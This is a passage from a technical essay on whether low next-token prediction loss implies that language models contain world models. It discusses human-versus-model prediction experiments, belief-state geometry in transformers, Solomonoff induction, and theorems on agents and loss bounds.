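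The same applies to discoveries. Suppose a model had worked out how to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. If a user typed "The solution to the alignment problem is", a good predictor still wouldn't write the solution, because nobody has published one and documents that start this way continue differently. Presenting the text as part of a textbook from 2050 would help little, because on today's internet such a text most likely comes from a discussion of how to prompt language models, or from an unusual forum. And if many explanations fit the existing text equally well, even an ideal predictor remains uncertain between them, since it can't run an experiment to decide.

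The objection is correct about a predictor's outputs, but it doesn't show what the predictor computes internally. Maia-2 predicted blunders while its internal activity contained most of the information needed to find the best move. And where a text records the truth, as in a list of factors or an accurate report of an experiment, a better prediction is also a more accurate belief. Janus argued that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by the structure of the universe that all the texts together imply, not by the most capable author in the dataset. The objection shows that recovering this structure wouldn't be enough to make a model state it, but not how much of it a model could recover.

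### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on the models' training task. Sixty participants read passages of web text one token at a time and guessed each next token before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

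Models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not to guess just one, so a second experiment asked 54 people for probabilities. Each question showed a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and participants stated how confident they were in each. Shlegeris and colleagues used these answers to estimate people's loss, which was higher than the small GPT-2 model's. This estimate is rougher because it uses only 120 passages and people are bad at giving well-calibrated probabilities. Unfamiliarity with tokens may also have hurt people's performance in both experiments. The gap between people and models in the guessing game shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

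Even so, the comparison supports Yudkowsky's distinction between writing and predicting. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 but predicted text less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those with rare names or facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests that the models may predict better partly because they have more general knowledge.

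The result also means that a lower loss than a person's is no sign of greater intelligence, though people sometimes infer otherwise from Yudkowsky's argument. Small models surpassed humans at next-token prediction while they were still far worse than humans at most other things.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested the example of the results section. Experts altered 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal so that each reported a different but plausible result. A model's choice was the version to which it gave the higher probability per token. On average, the models chose the real abstract 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists and 50 percent for guessing. Base models did better than versions trained further for chat. Accuracy fell sharply when the models received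 only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods as well.

These models may have done well without understanding the experiments. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained much smaller models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers, and trained some of the models on text spelled backwards. The backward models did as well as the forward ones, and the largest of both kinds beat the experts. So the models didn't need to read a study in the order in which people reason about it. Learning which findings tend to go with which methods may be enough to get much of the score.

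Predicting a result is harder without two versions to choose from. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that were published after March 2025. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. The experts could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they judged least predictable to about 80 percent on those they judged most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however predictable they judged an outcome to be. These models were also trained extensively on tasks other than text prediction, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are only indirect evidence about what models learn from predicting text.

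### Outplaying the players in the data

Chess is a cleaner test of whether a model can exceed its sources, because ratings measure skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the text of online games, limiting each model's training data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish at several reduced strengths. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

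The models surpassed their sources only when the researchers chose moves at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, a program draws each move with the probability the model gives it. As the temperature approaches zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that drawing moves from an ideal predictor's probabilities cannot give better results than the best player's, assuming that every player is equally likely to have produced the move in any given position. The predictor's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so drawing from them gives the players' average result. But if each player finds the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, drawing from the probabilities finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while taking the most likely move finds it every time.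 Taking the most likely move works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among many other moves.

If most players make the same mistake, the majority vote will be that mistake, as with the riddle. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves in the third model's training data, and suggest that this is why it failed. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. The model found moves that weak players often find, but did so more consistently.

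Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can exceed its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of its facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right over 80 percent of the time. A model could also become nearly perfect when each expert knew only 1 percent, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Combining specialists in this way doesn't in principle depend on low temperature, because an ideal predictor gives more weight to lawyers when the question is about law. It may be the most familiar way language models exceed any single author.

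Combining facts known to different experts was much harder. On questions from Abreu and colleagues that required two such facts, the model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on which answers were common. When it wrote down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60 percent, but each step then required only a fact that some expert had written about.

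None of these experiments shows a model finding something beyond the reach of all its sources combined. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined that a good enough predictor might write a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis if given a heading that announces a verified one. AI systems' mathematical discoveries in 2026 don't settle whether text prediction alone could get that far, because those systems were trained on more than text prediction.

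## What must a perfect predictor keep track of?

Part of the ideal-predictor argument is a theorem from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theorem applies to predictors with zero excess loss. It is only about what information from the text so far such a predictor can discard without predicting less accurately, not about worlds or minds.

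### Causal states

A history is the text so far. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that any summary of the history that allows perfect prediction of all continuations must differ between histories from different causal states, except for histories whose total probability is zero. The summary may also distinguish histories within the same causal state, but the smallest such summary records only the causal state.

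For the central step of the proof, suppose two histories have the same summary, but some continuation is more probable after one than after the other. A predictor that works from the summary alone must give that continuation the same probability after both, so it is wrong for at least one. If both histories have some chance of occurring, its average loss is above the entropy floor, and it isn't a perfect predictor. This step doesn't need Shalizi and Crutchfield's assumptions of an infinitely long past and a source whose statistics never change, neither of which is true of human writing.

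For example, a source of zeros and ones might have two hidden states, A and B. In state A, the next bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The source stays in A after a 0 and moves to B after a 1. In state B, the next bit is always 1, and the source then returns to A. Every run of 1s between two 0s therefore has even length. A source that emits tokens as it moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities is called a hidden Markov model.

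Once a 0 has appeared, a predictor can work out the hidden state by counting the 1s since the last 0. The state is A if the count is even and B if it is odd. Histories that end in 0111 and 01111 are equally common in this source, but after 0111 a 1 is certain, while after 01111 either bit may follow. If a predictor treats these histories alike, its best option is to give 1 a probability of 0.75 after both, which makes its average loss 0.81 bits instead of 0.5. A perfect predictor must therefore track whether the count is odd or even (its parity). It does not have to store the count itself, because a 0 followed by two 1s and a 0 followed by two hundred lead to the same futures with the same probabilities.

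No fixed window of recent bits is enough. Suppose a predictor receives only the last 100 bits, and all of them are 1s. The last 0 may have come just before the window or one place earlier, and these two cases require different predictions. A longer window has the same problem with longer runs of 1s, but such runs are so rare that a predictor with a long window loses very little accuracy.

### From the next token to the whole future

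Training scores only the prediction of the next token, but causal states depend on the probabilities of continuations of every length. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point in this cycle. Whether it sees 01 or 10, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 if the predictor saw 01, and has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 if it saw 10.

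A perfect predictor that keeps only a summary of the past, updated with each new token, must retain information that affects later tokens even when it doesn't affect the next one, because it can't recover that information later. If its next-token probabilities are always right, multiplying them gives the right probability for every continuation, so its summary must distinguish all the causal states. This is why a training objective that concerns one token at a time can reward keeping information about the distant future.

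### Belief states

A predictor of the even-runs source knows the hidden state as soon as a 0 appears. With most sources it never becomes certain and has to make do with a belief state, the probabilities that an observer who knows the source assigns to its hidden states after seeing a history. (The term doesn't imply that anything has beliefs in the ordinary sense.) Write η for the belief state as a row of probabilities. For each token x, let T(x) be the table of probabilities that the source moves from one hidden state to another while emitting x. After x arrives, the new belief state is

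η′ = η T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η T(x)).

The multiplication weights each hidden state by how likely it was to produce the token, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. For example, an observer who joins the even-runs source at a random point gives state A a probability of 2/3. If the first bit is 1, this falls to 1/2. A second 1 brings it back to 2/3, and it keeps alternating until the first 0, when the observer knows the state for certain.

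Histories that lead to the same belief state also belong to the same causal state. The reverse holds only if the description of the source has no redundant hidden states. For example, we could describe the even-runs source with two copies of state A that behave identically, but telling them apart would not improve any predictions. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same source. A perfect predictor therefore has to track the process behind the text only as far as it affects the text's probabilities.

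Belief states also explain one way in which predicting text is harder than writing it. A source with three hidden states is in only one of them at a time, but its predictor may need infinitely many belief states, because almost every history can lead to slightly different probabilities for those three states.

### What the theorem leaves open

A perfect predictor need not represent facts that leave no trace in text. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same point about agents that bet on outcomes. No theorem can show that such an agent must distinguish what its tasks never test. When the tasks do test a distinction, an agent that ignores it does worse. Suppose an agent's memory is the same for two equally common histories, and an event has a probability of 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. However the agent bets, it wins half the time on average, when it could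 have won three quarters of the time by telling the histories apart. The loss in language-model training is stricter than such bets. Someone betting on the next bit of the even-runs source could always choose 1 and lose nothing by ignoring parity, but a language model that ignored parity would have a higher loss.

The theorem also constrains only what information a predictor must keep, not how it stores or uses that information. The complete history is itself a summary that distinguishes all the causal states, so a program could meet the requirement by saving the text. For ordinary writing, even the smallest sufficient summary may contain nearly all of the text, since almost any sentence might be quoted later. Two novels with different first lines are then in different causal states, so a perfect predictor has to remember the first line, even though doing so has little to do with modelling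 the world.

A perfect predictor's probabilities must reflect the differences between causal states by the time those differences begin to affect the next token. This establishes, for perfect predictors, the second of the three conclusions distinguished earlier, the one about outputs. The strongest conclusion, that the network contains a world model, still requires the premise that no shortcut would give the same outputs.

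The gap is especially clear in a transformer, which can reread its context. It computes separate internal values at each token's position, and no single position has to hold the whole state. On the even-runs source, it could find the most recent 0 at every step and work out the parity from how far back it is, without passing the parity along. Teoh and colleagues point out that correct next-token predictions therefore don't guarantee that the final internal values at each position contain everything needed to predict the rest of the text. They prove that these values are sufficient if the network can also predict its next internal state perfectly from the current one and the next token.

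Limited computing power also changes what an ideal predictor must track. A bounded predictor doesn't need to distinguish causal states if it can't use the difference between them, as with states that correspond to different seeds of the pseudorandom generator described earlier.

### Belief states in small transformers

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks track belief states, and in what form. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources whose belief states they could calculate. The transformers had four layers, with 64 internal values per position in each layer. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and a token for each. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, then emits the token for the state it is in with probability 0.85. If the first token belongs to the first state, an observer's probabilities for the three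 states go from 1/3 each to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second token belongs to the second state, they become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one of the three hidden states. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted together. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 values in the last layer to the three probabilities, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of histories and belief states, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was not creating the fractal by itself.

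Mess3 is a weak test, however. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next-token probabilities of Mess3 determine its belief state through a linear formula. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents the belief state from one that represents only the probabilities it is about to output. This comes close to the trivial case that Li and colleagues exclude from their definition of a world model, where a simple function could compute the state from the output.

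A second source gives better evidence. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The probe failed on every individual layer, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues gave it the activity of all layers at once. They then compared distances between pairs of belief states in the network with the true distances. The R², or share of variation explained, was 0.95, compared with only 0.31 when they used distances between next-token probabilities instead. So the network kept information about the future that it didn't need for its next prediction.

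The theorem doesn't predict that networks represent this information linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They didn't intervene on the networks' activity, so their experiment shows that the belief states were present but not that the networks used them.

High R² values also require some caution. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers trained on the tokens of interacting agents. Probes for belief states reached an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after it. Even random processing preserves a lot of information about a short history, and a probe can recover much of the belief state from that information.

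### How the networks do it

Exact belief updating is sequential, since each belief state depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how transformers trained on Mess3 approximate the updates under this constraint. Attention, the component that combines information from earlier tokens, starts with the probabilities for an observer who has seen no tokens and adds a separate correction for each token, which shrinks exponentially with the token's distance. The result differs from the correct belief state because it leaves out interactions between tokens, but the next stage of the network brings it close.

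A network may also do something simpler. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a single source with three hidden states. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. A fixed window can't in general be perfect for such a source, but it can come very close when the distant past hardly matters. A better method would then lower the loss only slightly, so training does little to favor one.

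More training doesn't necessarily lead to exact belief states either. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues. The excess loss and the probe's error fell together. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. The network may have been converging to a close approximation of the ideal belief states, perhaps because a transformer of limited size can't represent them exactly.

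Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a more systematic departure from perfect prediction. They combined the outputs of five hidden sources into one stream, with each of 432 tokens standing for one combination of the five outputs. Tracking the joint state of all five sources takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes only 10. When separate tracking lost no information, the trained networks used about 10 dimensions. The researchers then linked the sources so that separate tracking did lose information. The networks still learned to track the sources separately first, and added dimensions only gradually as training continued. They had an inductive bias towards dividing a process into parts, and because of it they missed distinctions early in training that a perfect predictor would have to make.

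### From toy sources towards language

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models, using sources the models had never trained on. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language models learned in context to predict the letters. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the language models' activations contained more information about the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain.

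The researchers also replaced the belief state in the models' activity at the last ten positions. The predictions shifted towards those that the new belief state implied, while inserting random belief states had no such effect. This is evidence that the models use the belief state, but every belief state includes next-token probabilities, which may account for most of the effect. The researchers chose sources that the models learn to predict nearly optimally. That accuracy alone wouldn't show that the models track belief states, because Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor with a memory of only three to five letters.

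Experiments with letters from an artificial source don't show what a model tracks in prose. To get closer to prose, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, pushed the internal activity of the language model Gemma-2-2B in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary-looking documents. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and from one token to the next the direction usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new model, with 110 million parameters, on the documents alone.

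A probe on the new model recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from inferring the direction from recent words, and only the small remainder from having learned how the hidden state moves. The evidence for real prose is even weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents, as preliminary evidence, 13 groups of internal features in Gemma-2-9B that might encode belief states.

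### The universal predictor

The observer in these experiments knows the source from the beginning, but the universal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, must infer it from the text. It treats every computer program as a possible source, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions, revising the weights as text arrives.

Solomonoff's method comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose the shortest program that computes the source's true probabilities P is K bits long. The universal predictor's average Q includes P with a weight of about 2^−K, so for every text x,

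Q(x) ≥ 2^−K × P(x), and therefore −log₂ Q(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K.

However long the text, the universal predictor's total loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities from the start, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. If a program for the even-runs source were 200 bits long, the universal predictor's extra loss would be at most about 200 bits, whether the sequence had a million bits or a billion. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound on the errors in the predicted probabilities. For a source of bits, the expected squared errors add up to no more than about 0.35 × K over an infinite sequence.

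The universal predictor achieves this by running all programs. It contains a model of the true source only because it contains a model of every computable source, including countless ones that have nothing to do with the text. No computer could do this, because no program can determine in general whether another program will finish. Inferring that a trained network has a world model because an ideal predictor has one takes the same form as inferring from Solomonoff's theorem that the network runs all programs, which nobody does. Even if a network's predictions come close to an ideal predictor's, the network may compute them differently.

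Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, see evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. Their claim is about how well these systems generalise, not whether they enumerate programs. They also consider a version of the method that has access to all existing information, and prove that another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the predictor's own code already contains information about the data.

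Shane Legg proved in 2006 that any predictor a computer can run must be complex if it is to be general. For any such predictor of bits, there is a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong at every step of that program's output, although the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must be at least about n bits long.

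Legg's theorem is about predictors that can cope with every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them, so it doesn't prove that good predictors of text must have a rich internal structure. Predicting a single source may require very little. For the even-runs source, two states are enough once a 0 has appeared. Complexity in Legg's sense is also only the length of the shortest program, so a table of a million random bits is extremely complex even though it doesn't model anything.

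## What does a low but finite loss guarantee?

The theorem about causal states applies only to predictors with zero excess loss, which no trained network achieves. Almost zero excess loss does not guarantee that a predictor keeps track of almost everything a perfect one does. For example, in the even-runs source, every run of 1s between two 0s has even length, but a predictor can come extremely close to the source's entropy floor without any general rule for telling odd counts from even ones.

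### A memory of twenty bits

A table could have one row for every string of 20 bits, about a million rows in all. Each row would contain the correct probability that the next bit is a 1, given only those 20 bits. If the string contains a 0, the prediction is perfect, because the number of 1s since the last 0 determines the hidden state. The table's predictions can therefore be wrong only when the last 20 bits are all 1s.

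The source emits a 1 with probability 1/2 in state A and always emits a 1 in state B. A run of twenty 1s includes ten visits to A, whichever state the source starts from, so its probability is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024.

After twenty 1s, the source is back in the state it started from. The 1s were equally likely from either state, so they don't help to tell which one that was. The table can do no better than use the long-run probabilities, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and it gives another 1 a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1, which is 2/3. Its average loss at such a point is

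2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.918 bits.

A perfect predictor tracks the state. Its loss is one bit in A and zero in B, which averages to 0.667 bits per symbol, the entropy floor of this source. The table's loss is about 0.25 bits higher, but only at one position in 1024, so its average excess is about 0.00025 bits per symbol, which puts it within 0.04 percent of the floor. Every two further bits of memory would halve the excess again.

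Yet the table has no general parity rule. After a 0 and twenty-one 1s, the next bit must be a 1, but the table gives a 0 a probability of 1/3, and that probability stays the same however much longer the run gets. When we sample bits from the table, about one 0 in a thousand begins a run of at least twenty 1s, and 40 percent of those runs have an odd length, which the real source never produces.

Much more complicated sources behave in a similar way. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between past and future, the number of bits that the whole past reveals about the whole future. The idea is that whenever a predictor with a short memory does worse than one that sees the full past, the next symbol reveals something about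 the past that the short memory lacked. Only I bits can be learned this way, so the predictor can't keep doing much worse for long.

For a source with n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n bits. This maximum is one bit for the even-runs source, so the bound for a 20-bit memory is 0.05 bits, about 200 times the actual figure.

The bound doesn't depend on how far back the relevant symbols are. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats one long string forever. If the string is a million random bits, the pattern spans a million symbols, but the last 30 bits are nearly always enough to find the current place in the string. They also point out that, for some sources, storing everything about the past that is relevant to the future takes a memory exponentially larger than I. So near-perfect prediction can take far less memory than perfect prediction.

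No such table could exist for text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Sharan and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about computational hardness, that for some sources no efficient method can succeed with much less data than the table needs. Nobody knows whether I is small for human writing, where a novel may return to a detail from hundreds of pages earlier. The result implies that a low average loss is weak evidence against the possibility that language models work like short tables, though it doesn't imply that they do.

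Sharan and colleagues similarly argue that average error may be a poor measure for training and evaluating models where long-range structure matters, because correctly predicting common words like "the" counts for too much. They suggest scoring only selected positions, as a question-answering test does, or giving more credit for rarer words. In the detective novel example, working out the culprit instead of guessing among six suspects saves about 2.5 bits on one token, which lowers the average loss over a 100,000-token novel by only about 0.000025 bits per token.

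### From the loss to tests on the output

A low loss does guarantee something about the text a model writes. Cao and Vempala consider tests that read the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that come next, and then either flag those tokens or let them pass. A test might look for bad grammar, say, or for wrong sums. Its advantage is how much more often it flags tokens written by the model than tokens from the actual document, averaged over starting points. If ε is the excess loss in nats per token, every such test satisfies

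advantage ≤ √(kε/2).

Excess losses add up along the text, so the model's distribution over the next k tokens has an average divergence from the true distribution of at most about kε. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have divergence D, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2). This includes the event that a test flags the text.

At an excess loss of 0.1 nats, the bound is 0.22 for one token and 0.5 for five. At 20 tokens it reaches 1 and rules nothing out. To keep the bound at 0.1 over 100 tokens, the excess loss would have to be 0.0002 nats.

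The 20-bit table meets even that standard. Its excess loss is 0.00017 nats per bit, so no test on 100 bits can have an advantage above about 0.09. A test that looks for odd-length runs would detect the table in only about 1 percent of 100-bit continuations.

The bound covers text that the model generates, even though training measures the loss only on genuine text. It also holds for every test, however complicated. But using it requires knowing the excess loss, which researchers can't observe for ordinary writing.

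### When the loss stops falling

Cao and Vempala's main theorem avoids this problem. It uses whether a somewhat larger network achieves a lower loss, which researchers could in principle observe, instead of the distance to the floor. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed number of internal values forward.

The proof starts from the fact that a successful test can be used to improve the model. If a test flags 30 percent of the model's continuations but only 10 percent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.2. Multiplying the model's probability for every flagged continuation by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 makes the continuations that pass about 6 percent more probable. Since 90 percent of real continuations pass, the change raises the probability of most real continuations, and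 the loss falls by about 0.036 nats for each block of k tokens. Cao and Vempala prove that a test with advantage a always allows a reduction of at least a²/(4k) nats per token.

A slightly larger network can carry out this reweighting by combining the original network, the test, and some extra nodes that run through the possible continuations. So if a small test has an advantage greater than a against the best network of one size, some network of the next size has a loss at least a²/4k lower. If the next size lowers the best achievable loss by less than that, no small test has such an advantage, including tests nobody has thought of.

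The loss can't keep falling by that much at every size, because it starts no higher than the loss of a uniform guess and can't go below zero. For tests of 20 tokens, an advantage of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.000125 nats per token, so at most about 87,000 increases in size can each lower the loss by more than that. The procedure picks its starting size at random from ten times that many sizes, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that training networks of two sizes is enough.

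A model can pass all these tests and still have a large excess loss. A model that gives even odds to every bit of the pseudorandom string described earlier is an extreme case. The theorem therefore guarantees less than the direct bound, but it can apply where the direct bound is vacuous.

However, the theorem assumes a network with the lowest loss among all networks of a given size, measured on the true distribution of text. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find such a network, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text finding one would take. The tests must themselves be small recurrent networks with limited running time. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which most current language models are.

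The theorem's construction is also far too large and slow to be practical. With the figures above and a test of 1,000 nodes, it needs a network of more than 100 trillion nodes. The running time is a bigger obstacle, because a network that tries every 20-token continuation has to consider about 10^94 of them for each token it predicts. Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some sources, such as texts that give a large number before its factors. A network has to factor the number to predict what comes next, while a small test can check the factors by multiplying them.

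Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem's conclusion is only about a model's outputs. Suppose a small test can check whether the characters in a story stay in the rooms where the story has put them. A model that the theorem covers will put characters in the wrong room about as often as human authors do, at least over the next k tokens. This guarantees that the model's outputs reflect the relevant distinctions, but it doesn't show that the network contains a world model.

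The networks constructed in the proof are rather poor candidates for one. Each adds another test to an earlier network, so after thousands of steps the result would be a collection of filters, each of which suppresses one kind of mistake. Trained networks presumably don't look like that, but the theorem would still be true if they did.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Other theorems do show that good performance implies a world model, but they are about agents that act in an environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can observe the full state of their environment and pursue goals made up of several steps. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, whereas the definition used so far concerns a network's internal states.

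The proof recovers these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot has to try a door that sometimes sticks 100 times, and it must commit at the start to opening it either at most r times or more than r times. A competent robot commits to "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches about the median number of openings. If it switches at 30, the door opens about 30 percent of the time, and anyone who can pose enough of these goals can work this out from the robot's choices alone.

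The theorem requires competence at every goal up to some length. If an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on all goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the estimate of a probability of 0.3 is off by at most 0.07. For longer goals, this maximum error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their length.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next state. It can act optimally just by knowing which action is most likely to produce the state it wants. No procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from its choices.

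The theorem requires competence at every goal, which is a strong requirement. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The transition probabilities recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

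Nayebi proves theorems that need only good performance on average. The agent bets on whether some event will happen. Its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it misses. If the event has probability p, write m for the distance between p and 1/2, and w for the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Then

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.75 and the agent bets against it 30 percent of the time. The agent wins 60 percent of its bets (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), when it could have won 75 percent. Its regret is 0.2, which matches the formula with m = 0.25 and w = 0.3.

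The regret from a wrong choice grows with m, so a low average regret limits how often the agent can be wrong about bets that are not close. Suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half of all bets have an m of at least 0.25. A wrong choice on one of those bets has a regret of at least 0.667, so the agent chooses wrongly on at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.667), or 15 percent, of them. It must therefore have some way of telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

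The same reasoning limits how often the agent's memory can be identical after histories that call for different predictions. Suppose the average regret is 0.02, and consider pairs of histories and bets in which the event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other. The agent's memory can be the same for both histories in at most 6 percent of the cases tested.

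None of this forces the agent to make distinctions that its bets never test. An average can also be low without the agent modelling anything, because always betting yes works well if nearly every event on offer happens. Nayebi's theorems about hidden states therefore assume that each answer is clearly the right one reasonably often.

Simple bets also don't reveal the probabilities themselves. An agent that thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 makes the same even-odds bet as one that thinks it is 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting doesn't in general determine the probabilities, but that bets at many different odds do.

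Even an agent that knows the effects of actions may not know what would have happened if someone had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a lamp comes on half the time, whether or not anyone presses a button. The button might do nothing, or pressing it might always reverse what would otherwise have happened. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can predict the lamp as well as possible without knowing which is true. Nayebi shows this with a similar pair of environments.

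*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent theorem about memory under the worst-case assumption that an agent does nearly as well as possible in every one of a family of environments. The agent isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose that two of these environments lead it to the same state but require different actions there. Its memory must then usually differ between them when it reaches that state. If the agent always reaches the state, and a wrong action there loses ten times as much reward as the total shortfall we allow, its distributions over memories in the two environments can overlap by at most 20 percent (ignoring any discount for later rewards).

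The memory can separate the two environments without recording how either one works. A memory that held only "turn left here" or "turn right here" would satisfy the theorem. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues have to add goals that test predictions of single steps, and assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action serves those goals.

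### From agents to text

The theorem that short-sighted agents need no world model does not apply to language models, even though they are trained on one token at a time. The theorem assumes that an agent reveals only which action it prefers, and the training loss requires more than that, as the earlier comparison with betting showed.

The positive half of Richens and colleagues' result is almost trivial for language models. It uses either-or goals to recover probabilities from an agent that never states them, but we can read a language model's probabilities directly. If we trained a model on complete records of states and actions, its probabilities for the next state would estimate how the environment works. A model trained on ordinary text estimates what people write next. The ideal-predictor argument has to get from those estimates to the world behind the text, and a theorem about fully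 observed environments can't justify that step.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state. It includes a warning that applies equally to text. If every state produces the same observation, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities at all, and nobody can recover them from the agent's choices. (It also finds that the estimates get worse for agents that choose at random between options, because such an agent can be nearly optimal without settling which option is better.)

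Nayebi's argument applies better to models with low but finite loss, because it relies on averages and the training loss is an average. Suppose again that two histories are equally common, and the next token is "yes" with probability 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other, and otherwise "no". A predictor that makes the same prediction after both has an excess loss of at least 0.19 bits on average at those positions. If its overall excess loss is 0.01 bits per token, at most about 5 percent of all positions can involve a confusion this large. This bound holds for any architecture, even if the loss isn't the lowest possible.

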